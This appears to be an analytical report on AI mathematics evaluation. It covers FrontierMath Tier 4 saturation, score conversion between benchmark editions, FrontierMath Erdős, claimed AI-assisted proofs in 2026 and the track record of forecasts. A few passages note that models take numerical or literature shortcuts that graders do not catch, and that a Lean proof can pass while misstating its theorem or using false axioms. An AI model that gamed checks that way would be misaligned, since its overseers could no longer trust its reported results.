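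## FrontierMath and how to read a score that stops rising

FrontierMath, the main source of hard problems for Epoch's mathematics index, has few problems left that models can't solve. The top score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, so it will now level off whether or not models keep improving. In 2025, scores on the easier tiers also seemed to be nearing a limit, at under 70%, but that limit was a poor predictor of later models' scores.

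### What the test measures

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, after working with more than 60 mathematicians on its problems, most of which it keeps private. At first, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the research-level ones, thought AI might not solve the hardest for several years. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

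The problems come in four tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate work or olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early doctorate. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Most of its contributors are professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question. Epoch once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

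A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns a number or a symbolic expression. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run code, but it has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model that only guessed would score close to zero.

Because the grader checks only the answer, a model can take shortcuts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem on which the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. Scores on the test therefore somewhat overstate how much of the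 intended mathematics a model can do.

OpenAI's role raises another doubt. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. In the original edition, the company could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could also see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held out the remaining Tier 1–3 solutions and the other 20 Tier 4 problems with their solutions.

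If OpenAI's models did well because the company had seen the problems, they should do worse on the held-out ones. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the held-out problems and 52% on the others. On Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, scoring 55% against 25% on the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Anthropic's results are better evidence. The company has no such access, but its Claude Fable 5 still scored 88% on Tier 4, so OpenAI's access can't explain most of the rise. The held-out comparison would be almost useless for Astra, because a model that misses only one problem in total can't do much worse on one set than on the other.

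### From three problems to forty

Epoch normally reports scores only on the private problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these until June 2026, when Epoch published a corrected edition with 41.

| When | Model | Edition | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 9 of 48 |
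| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% | about 31 of 41 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. 量子位 puts the best score at launch at about 5%, which differs from Wolf's figure by less than one problem. GPT-5 Pro's result is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the two June results are from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI published Astra's score in its launch table. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which lists the institute's mathematics work, had no Tier 4 result for the November models by 26 November,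 so Astra's is the latest score in the series.

Test conditions changed over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models were running out of tokens more often. In an earlier trial on Tiers 1–3, the same increase had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. Gemini 3 Pro failed three Tier 4 problems because of technical errors and might otherwise have solved up to 12 in total. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch had to enter the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. These differences could explain changes of a few points, but not the whole rise in scores.

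Epoch declared the tier saturated in September, when Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before. This means that at least one model has solved each problem in at least one attempt. Astra's score of 97.6% is a separate measure. It missed one problem, which some model had solved at another time.

### Four reasons a score can stop rising

The simplest reason a score stops rising is that the test has few problems left that models can't solve. This has happened to one mathematics test after another. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI celebrated when a model scored 55% on grade-school problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 its top model could solve them easily. By late 2024, MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, had also become too easy to separate the leading models. In mid-2024,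 models could solve only the easiest problems on tests like the AIME competition. A year later, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reported two models tied at 85% on a combination of three such tests and Grok 4 at 88%. After that, gains had to be small, however good the next model was.

Faulty problems can keep a score well below 100%. If the answer key is wrong, even a model that solves the problem loses the point. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a mistake in its grader for one Tier 4 problem. The grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the problem is worth rechecking.

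After OpenAI noticed more errors than it expected, Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the problems and mathematicians check them one by one. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. In the corrected edition of 12 June, Epoch repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it repaired 12 and dropped seven.

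A score can also stall because the remaining problems are much harder than the rest. Epoch AI found such a gap among competition problems, which it rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. Public models in 2025 solved more than 95% of those rated up to 5. GPT-5 solved over two-thirds of those rated 6 or 7, and it got each one right at least once in four attempts, so it mainly lacked reliability. But even the unreleased models that did best at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad failed the one problem rated 9. On a test made up of problems rated 5 and 9, scores would rise quickly, stay flat for months while models improved, and then jump. Repeated attempts help show whether a model is unreliable on the remaining problems or unable to solve them, because it occasionally solves a problem it is merely unreliable on.

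The last possibility is that models have stopped getting better at mathematics. Scores would then stall with many sound problems still unsolved, including some only slightly harder than those already solved, and scores on other mathematics tests would stall at about the same time. Nothing like that had happened by September. Epoch AI gave Astra a general ECI score of 166, close to the 165.3 on its trend line, and Astra was relatively strong in mathematics, with a record 170 on the mathematics version.

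### What log-odds change

Percentages make progress near the top of a test look slow. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, correct for this by stretching both ends of the scale:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of problems solved. In log-odds, a score of 5% becomes −2.9, 48% becomes −0.1 and 97.6% becomes 3.7. Going from 5% to 48% adds 43 points, or 2.9 in log-odds, while going from 48% to 97.6% adds about 50 points, or 3.8 in log-odds. Going from 95% to 97.6% adds about 0.8 in log-odds, seven times as much as going from 48% to 50.6%, because it removes about half of the remaining errors.

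The choice of scale changes the apparent pace of progress in 2026. On the corrected edition, the score rose by about 12 points from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 and by about 10 from Fable 5 to Astra, so progress seems to slow slightly. In log-odds, the same gains are about 0.8 and 1.7, so the pace seems to roughly double.

Log-odds are the better scale if the logistic formula behind the ECI is roughly right, because steady growth in capability then produces a straight line. But the formula assumes that a test's problems are about equally hard and that none is faulty. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't correct for uneven or faulty problems, and it exaggerates the effect of single problems when scores are near the top.

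### Linking the two editions

The largest jump in the Tier 4 table, from 38% to about 75%, is between scores from two different editions of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out only seven weeks apart, so most of the jump probably came from the corrections. Measuring how much would require a model with a score on both editions.

Secondary websites report that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% on the original Tier 4 and 78.0% on the corrected one. Any calculation based on these scores is provisional without Epoch's own figures. The scores are plausible, since they match whole numbers of problems (19 of 48 and 32 of 41) and are close to those of neighbouring models.

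On those figures, the same model's score rose 38 points without the model improving. Dropping the seven removed problems raises its score from 19 of 48 to at most 19 of 41, or 46%. The 13 additional problems it solved are harder to explain. Epoch repaired only 12 Tier 4 problems, so even if the model had failed all 12 before and solved them all afterwards, it would have reached only 31 correct answers. At least one additional success must have come from a problem that Epoch had not changed.

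Chance could easily explain it. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. A change in the harness, meaning the tools and limits around the model, could also explain it. Epoch describes its standard harness as having the same instructions, tools and token limits for both editions. But Epoch had tested some earlier Pro models through the ChatGPT website, so it may not have used the standard harness for GPT-5.5 Pro.

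This link gives two simple ways to convert older scores. The first adds 1.7 in log-odds to every old score, assuming that the corrections made the whole test easier. The second multiplies every old percentage by 78.0/39.6 ≈ 1.97, assuming that faulty problems blocked strong and weak models alike.

| Model | Original edition | Converted by adding log-odds | Converted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
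| o4-mini | 6.3% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 77% | 74% |

The methods give nearly the same result for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored close to the linking model, but very different results for o4-mini. Multiplying is more believable, because to reach 27%, or 11 problems, o4-mini would have needed to solve at least eight of the 12 repaired problems after solving only three of the original 48. Scores on both editions from a second model, preferably a weak one, would be a better test.

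The sudden jump in spring 2026 disappears when the multiplied scores are used. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 74% in March, Fable 5 scores 88% in June, and Astra scores 97.6% in September. Joining the raw scores into one series would have shown a sudden breakthrough followed by a slowdown, both mostly caused by the correction.

### How much one problem matters

Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41 problems, and each problem adds 2.4 points. Most of the other scores on the corrected edition also correspond to whole numbers of problems. OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 87.8%, or 36 problems, while 量子位 gives it 90.2%, or 37, a difference of one problem.

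Even a lead of several problems can be weak evidence. Fable 5 missed five problems and Astra missed one. If Astra's miss was also one of Fable 5's, the two models disagreed on only four problems, all in Astra's favour. Two equally good models that disagreed on four problems would split them 4–0, one way or the other, one time in eight. Tier 4 alone doesn't prove that Astra is better at mathematics, though other tests also suggest it is.

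The same problem makes the test nearly useless for measuring Astra's successors, which can beat its score only by solving all 41 problems. If we assume, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of success on every problem, a model exactly as good as Astra's score implies would solve all 41 in about 36% of runs. A model with half Astra's error rate would do so in only about 60%.

Log-odds make this worse, because solving 39 of the 41 problems gives 3.0, solving 40 gives 3.7, and solving all 41 gives infinity. GPT-5 Pro came out in ChatGPT in August 2025, two months before developers could build on it. With the multiplied scores for the older models, log-odds rose by about 0.31 a month from then until GPT-5.4 Pro's release in March 2026, and by about 0.44 a month from March until Astra's release in September. If Astra had missed one more problem, the second figure would have been 0.32,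 and the apparent acceleration would have almost disappeared. Tier 4 can show that models improved enormously over the year, but not whether the pace changed towards the end.

### The 2025 estimate that 70% was the limit

A year before Tier 4 became saturated, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examined the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath's original edition. The best score in a single run was then 29%. Greg Burnham of Epoch wanted to know how many more problems models could solve if they had many attempts, since a model's successor may reliably solve problems that the model solves only occasionally.

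Burnham measured pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N rises in proportion to the logarithm of N. If so, each doubling of attempts would add the same number of points, and with enough attempts a model would solve every problem. He ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times to test this.

| Attempts (N) | Problems solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from doubling |
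|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the one before, so another 32 attempts might raise the total by half a point, and attempts beyond that might add nothing. Burnham concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. He had meant to use the model's high reasoning setting, but a bug gave him the medium one, which may have lowered the limit by a few points.

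He also picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This rules out a large stock of problems that the model could solve with a moderate number of extra attempts, but not problems that it would solve very rarely. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts and have an even chance of at least one success after 709. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

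Next he combined GPT-5's runs with 95 runs of models from several companies. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57%. The models' abilities overlapped heavily, and GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other run had solved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because it was the only one of these systems that could search the web.

Burnham got the 70% figure by extrapolating these results. More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add seven points, bringing the total to 64%. He had no good curve to extend for the other models, so he assumed they could add as much as ChatGPT Agent, another six points. He made the total as high as he reasonably could by assuming none of these gains would overlap. That left 30% of the problems unsolved. He allowed for errors in 10% of all the problems and concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably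 beyond the models of the time.

The allowance for errors was much too small, so part of the apparent limit on the models came from faulty problems. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. The 2026 review flagged fatal errors in about a third. If that share holds for Tiers 1–3, and a fatal error usually makes a model lose the point, only about 67% of the problems were properly solvable. Models had already solved 57%, so sound problems that they could not solve made up perhaps 10% of the test, half of Burnham's estimate.

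Even with a perfect answer key, the estimate would have applied to only one generation of models. Burnham's title refers to "today's models", and he expected newer ones to do better, calling Epoch's projection of a 70% score in the first half of 2026 believable. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same 290 problems in one run, which was more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs and as high as Burnham expected GPT-5 to get. In June The Decoder reported Epoch's score of 87% for Fable 5 on Tiers 1–3. That score isn't directly comparable because it used the corrected edition, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise from 29%. Even if all 85 problems GPT-5 solved were among the sound two-thirds of the original test, it would have scored only about 44% on those.

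Scores on Tier 4 followed a similar pattern. In March, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten times on the original edition, and the model solved 38% of the problems at least once. All models combined had solved only 42% across all runs. Six months later, models had collectively solved every problem in the corrected edition. A pass@N curve that levels off is therefore good evidence that more attempts by the same model won't help much, but it is a poor guide to how many problems the next model will solve.

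Burnham suggested that a more useful check for new records is to separate problems that some model had solved before from those that none had. Gains on the first kind mean that models have become more reliable, while gains on the second mean that they can do something new. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems, including four that no model had solved before. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, including only one that no model had solved before, so its record mostly reflected better reliability.

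Every further gain on Tier 4 will now be of the first kind, because models have solved each of its problems at least once. Replacing the test won't be easy. According to Epoch AI, Burnham argued in May that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform the models. Epoch has chosen to give up the last by testing models on problems that no human has solved, including FrontierMath Erdős, a set of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

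## Competitions, open problems and machine-checked proofs

Models now solve almost all of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so evidence of further progress in mathematics has to come from new competition problems and from open problems. The most impressive results of 2026 are solutions to open problems, and most of these solutions came from models that the public could not use at the time.

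### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 of 42, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Two mathematicians marked the solutions unofficially, using the contest's rules.

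In 2025 general language models read the Olympiad problems and wrote proofs in English within the students' time limit. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold. Olympiad coordinators officially graded Google's solutions, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's for the company. Neither company had released its model. The version of Deep Think that Google soon offered to subscribers was faster but, by Google's account, reached only bronze level on the same problems.

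An entrant in 2026 or later can improve on 35 points by at most seven.

### A controlled test on open problems

Open problems have no such ceiling, but someone has to choose them fairly and check the answers. Epoch AI did this with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

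A model passes by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, although GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had answered most of the questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

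Epoch's further runs suggest that Astra's two successes were not luck. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, and each solution cost less than $300. Another model equally good at these two problems would very probably have solved at least one.

Epoch also tried larger budgets and different agent settings, and Astra solved three more conjectures. One of them, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. He conjectured that the largest number in a set of n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling each time gives a fraction of one half, and mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false. The cheaper of its two successful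 attempts cost $405, too much for the result to count towards the benchmark score.

More spending therefore produces more solutions, but each additional one costs much more. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so each of the three additional solutions cost about $67,000. Epoch also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the conjectures that remain open, without solving any of them.

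Astra's 3% score may understate its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach the spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. The model must also prove any standard result it needs that isn't yet in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Anthropic reports that its agents needed almost two weeks and about six billion output tokens to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, even though they could follow Andrew Wiles's published proof. At Astra's list price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost about $300,000, a thousand times Epoch's limit for one problem.

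The score could also rise suddenly. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One new idea that solved all seven would add about ten percentage points, though Bloom would be surprised if that happened.

Two other projects show how the choice of problems affects results. First Proof uses questions that mathematicians have recently solved but not published, all with short proofs. In its second round, four AI systems earned at least one passing grade from expert referees on seven of the ten problems. FrontierMath Open Problems, an earlier Epoch benchmark, has 50 unsolved problems whose answers are objects that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Its first solution came in March 2026. But the program can't confirm that no such object exists, and Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required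 form, so even a perfect model could solve only 60–90% of them. The Lean format avoids this limit because a model can also earn credit by proving a conjecture false.

### The announced results of 2026

Outside these tests, companies and individual mathematicians chose their own problems and budgets. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. He said he had found it with Claude Fable 5, which was already public. Anyone with an algebra program can check such a counterexample. Fable 5 is also one of the four models that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, so a model that scores low there may still produce an important result on a different problem with an expert's help.

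In August Anthropic announced a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros lie at the negative even integers, and the conjecture is that all the others lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these other zeros are on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised the bound to 67.2%.

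An employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the main ideas by combining a paper from 2000 with more recent work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and a Lean version passed Comparator, the checking program that Epoch also uses.

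The percentage in the new bound describes the zeros in the long run, so even a bound of 100% would leave room for exceptions to the hypothesis. The result therefore did not mean that two-thirds of the work was done. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

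The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that agents running an unreleased model had resolved a version of this problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents reached their result on 5 September after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

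A dispute over the proof's origin began immediately. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just announced a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleged, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently, by completely different means. OpenAI says, however, that it started work after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with the pair. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing a BBC report of 2 December, says that researchers still have less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

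On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it supplied Lean proofs for many of them and warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 are confirmed results. Landymore (2026) adds in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the company's proofs are impractically long and hard to understand.

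On 20 November, Levent Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he believed proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. OpenAI's work seems to have helped too. thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the project begins with an OpenAI announcement of 6 October about a "Stepanov determinant".

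According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each point. If the function can have at most d zeros, counting repeats, and each point uses up m of them, there are at most d/m points. Finding repeated zeros requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

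Alpöge says he found the right setting and Claude then proposed the length of the chain. For a count of primes up to X, it suggested √X. The same quantity appears in a standard restatement of the hypothesis:

|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C · √X · (ln X)²

Here ψ(X) is a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, and C is a constant. The count is close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the difference between them never gets much larger than √X.

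### What the Lean check settled

Only a machine could check 17 million lines quickly. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them. The kernel could contain a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

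The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers had accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, one independent checker accepted the proof in 28 minutes and another in three. An error in the deduction is now very unlikely.

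A valid deduction can still prove the wrong theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though the statement means something else. A user can also redefine basic operations, add a false axiom or use a placeholder for a missing part of the proof. Lean's kernel can't check whether the statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind, so people have to read it.

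*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have written it to suit his argument. The statement matches the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function other than the negative even integers has real part 1/2. (It also excludes the point 1, where the function has no true value but Lean has to assign one.) Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement, and Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

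The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised version, which covers a larger family of functions. Sutherland's checks also covered some statements related to that version.

Navier–Stokes is harder to state. A Lean version has to specify which flows and forces to allow and what counts as a breakdown, and a mistake in any of these definitions could change the problem. The official description of the prize problem allows a proof of breakdown to use an outside force that meets certain conditions, but such a proof would leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

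A machine check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician, told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand the Riemann proof, though he thought an argument that passed the computer's check would very probably convince him too. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

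The length of the code made the proof look harder than it may be. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that the figure was a joke and that much of the code was probably unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published an easier-to-read version of about 300,000 lines and another of only 76,000. The shorter one has also passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing an explanation for mathematicians with the help of several AI models. The second draft was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

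The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has stricter requirements than a Lean check. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* lists publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported on 4 December that the institute had not decided whether AI-assisted work could win the prize. A forecasting question about when AI will "solve" a problem therefore needs to specify a test. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed a Lean check in November 2026 but can't meet Clay's requirements before the end of 2028.

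### What announced results leave out

Even a fully verified theorem is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao noted that companies announce successes and stay silent about failures. If one company solved ten of 20 problems and another solved ten of 2,000, their announcements would look the same, although their success rates would be 50% and 0.5%. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have this problem, because the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many questions the model attempted.

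OpenAI's figures for September partly show how much work on failures and side projects lies behind a success. Its agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted. About 130 billion of those went to Navier–Stokes, so more than half went to other problems.

Selection is a weaker objection to the Riemann result. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for decades people had named solving this problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody can say that Anthropic searched through famous problems until it found an easy one and then declared it important. But one success, even on a problem chosen in advance, is not enough to estimate a success rate.

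Costs also vary too much for a list of results to be a useful guide to a model's ability. Claude's zeta bound took 31 million output tokens, and the Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,200 times as many. At Astra's public price, the zeta bound would cost about $1,550 and the Navier–Stokes effort $6.5 million. Willison's estimate of $15 million uses the same price but covers everything OpenAI's agents attempted. Both companies' internal costs may be far from these figures, but the large difference in token use remains. When a problem is solved only after millions of dollars of computing, the result is evidence about the company's budget as well as its model.

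People contributed very different amounts to these results. For the zeta bound, the employee mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", and Claude made the mathematical choices. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert in number theory spent six weeks on the project and chose the approach that worked. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which is good evidence that Claude can develop a promising idea but much weaker evidence that it would have found the idea alone. FrontierMath Erdős excludes human help, so its 3% is a better guide to what a model can do by itself on a modest budget.

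A model may also find a solution that somebody has already published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's correction that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Lean would not have caught the mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

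### Mathematical progress without launches

Of the main results in 2026, only the Jacobian counterexample came from a model that was public at the time.

| Result in 2026 | Model | Public at the time? | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample, July | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Anyone can verify it by computer algebra |
| Two FrontierMath Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | No, but launched in September | Lean |
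| Zeta bound of 67.2%, August | Research version of Claude | No | Lean; outside experts examined the paper |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | Internal OpenAI model | No | Lean check by OpenAI; researchers less confident |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Same OpenAI model | No | Lean for many; others may contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal version of Claude | No | Lean, with several independent checkers |

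Someone following only model release dates would have had almost no hint of these results. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in the middle of Alpöge's six weeks, and he and an unreleased Claude reached their proof a week later. He could have published the same proof on the same day even if Anthropic had released nothing that autumn.

But an unreleased model is not always stronger than a public one. Anthropic describes the internal model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which customers could already use. In the other cases, part of the advantage may have come from large token budgets, thousands of cooperating agents or expert guidance. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites The Guardian's figure of 10,000 AI systems for OpenAI's September effort, far more than an ordinary customer would run. Giving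 a public model the same budget and human help on a new problem would show how much of the advantage comes from the model itself.

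## How past forecasts of mathematical capability turned out

In 2025 a panel of experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude produced their Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Nearly all forecasts of AI mathematics made several years ahead have predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts for the coming year have been more accurate, though several predicted faster progress than occurred.

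### The MATH benchmark, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on the benchmark each June until 2025. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). But Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022.

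Google published that result on the day the first forecast came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been almost six points too high. The size of the error therefore depended on the date, but forecasters did underestimate progress, since the score expected for 2025 arrived three years early.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which may have made them look overconfident. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that faced no such limit. Samotsvety had placed 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were high.

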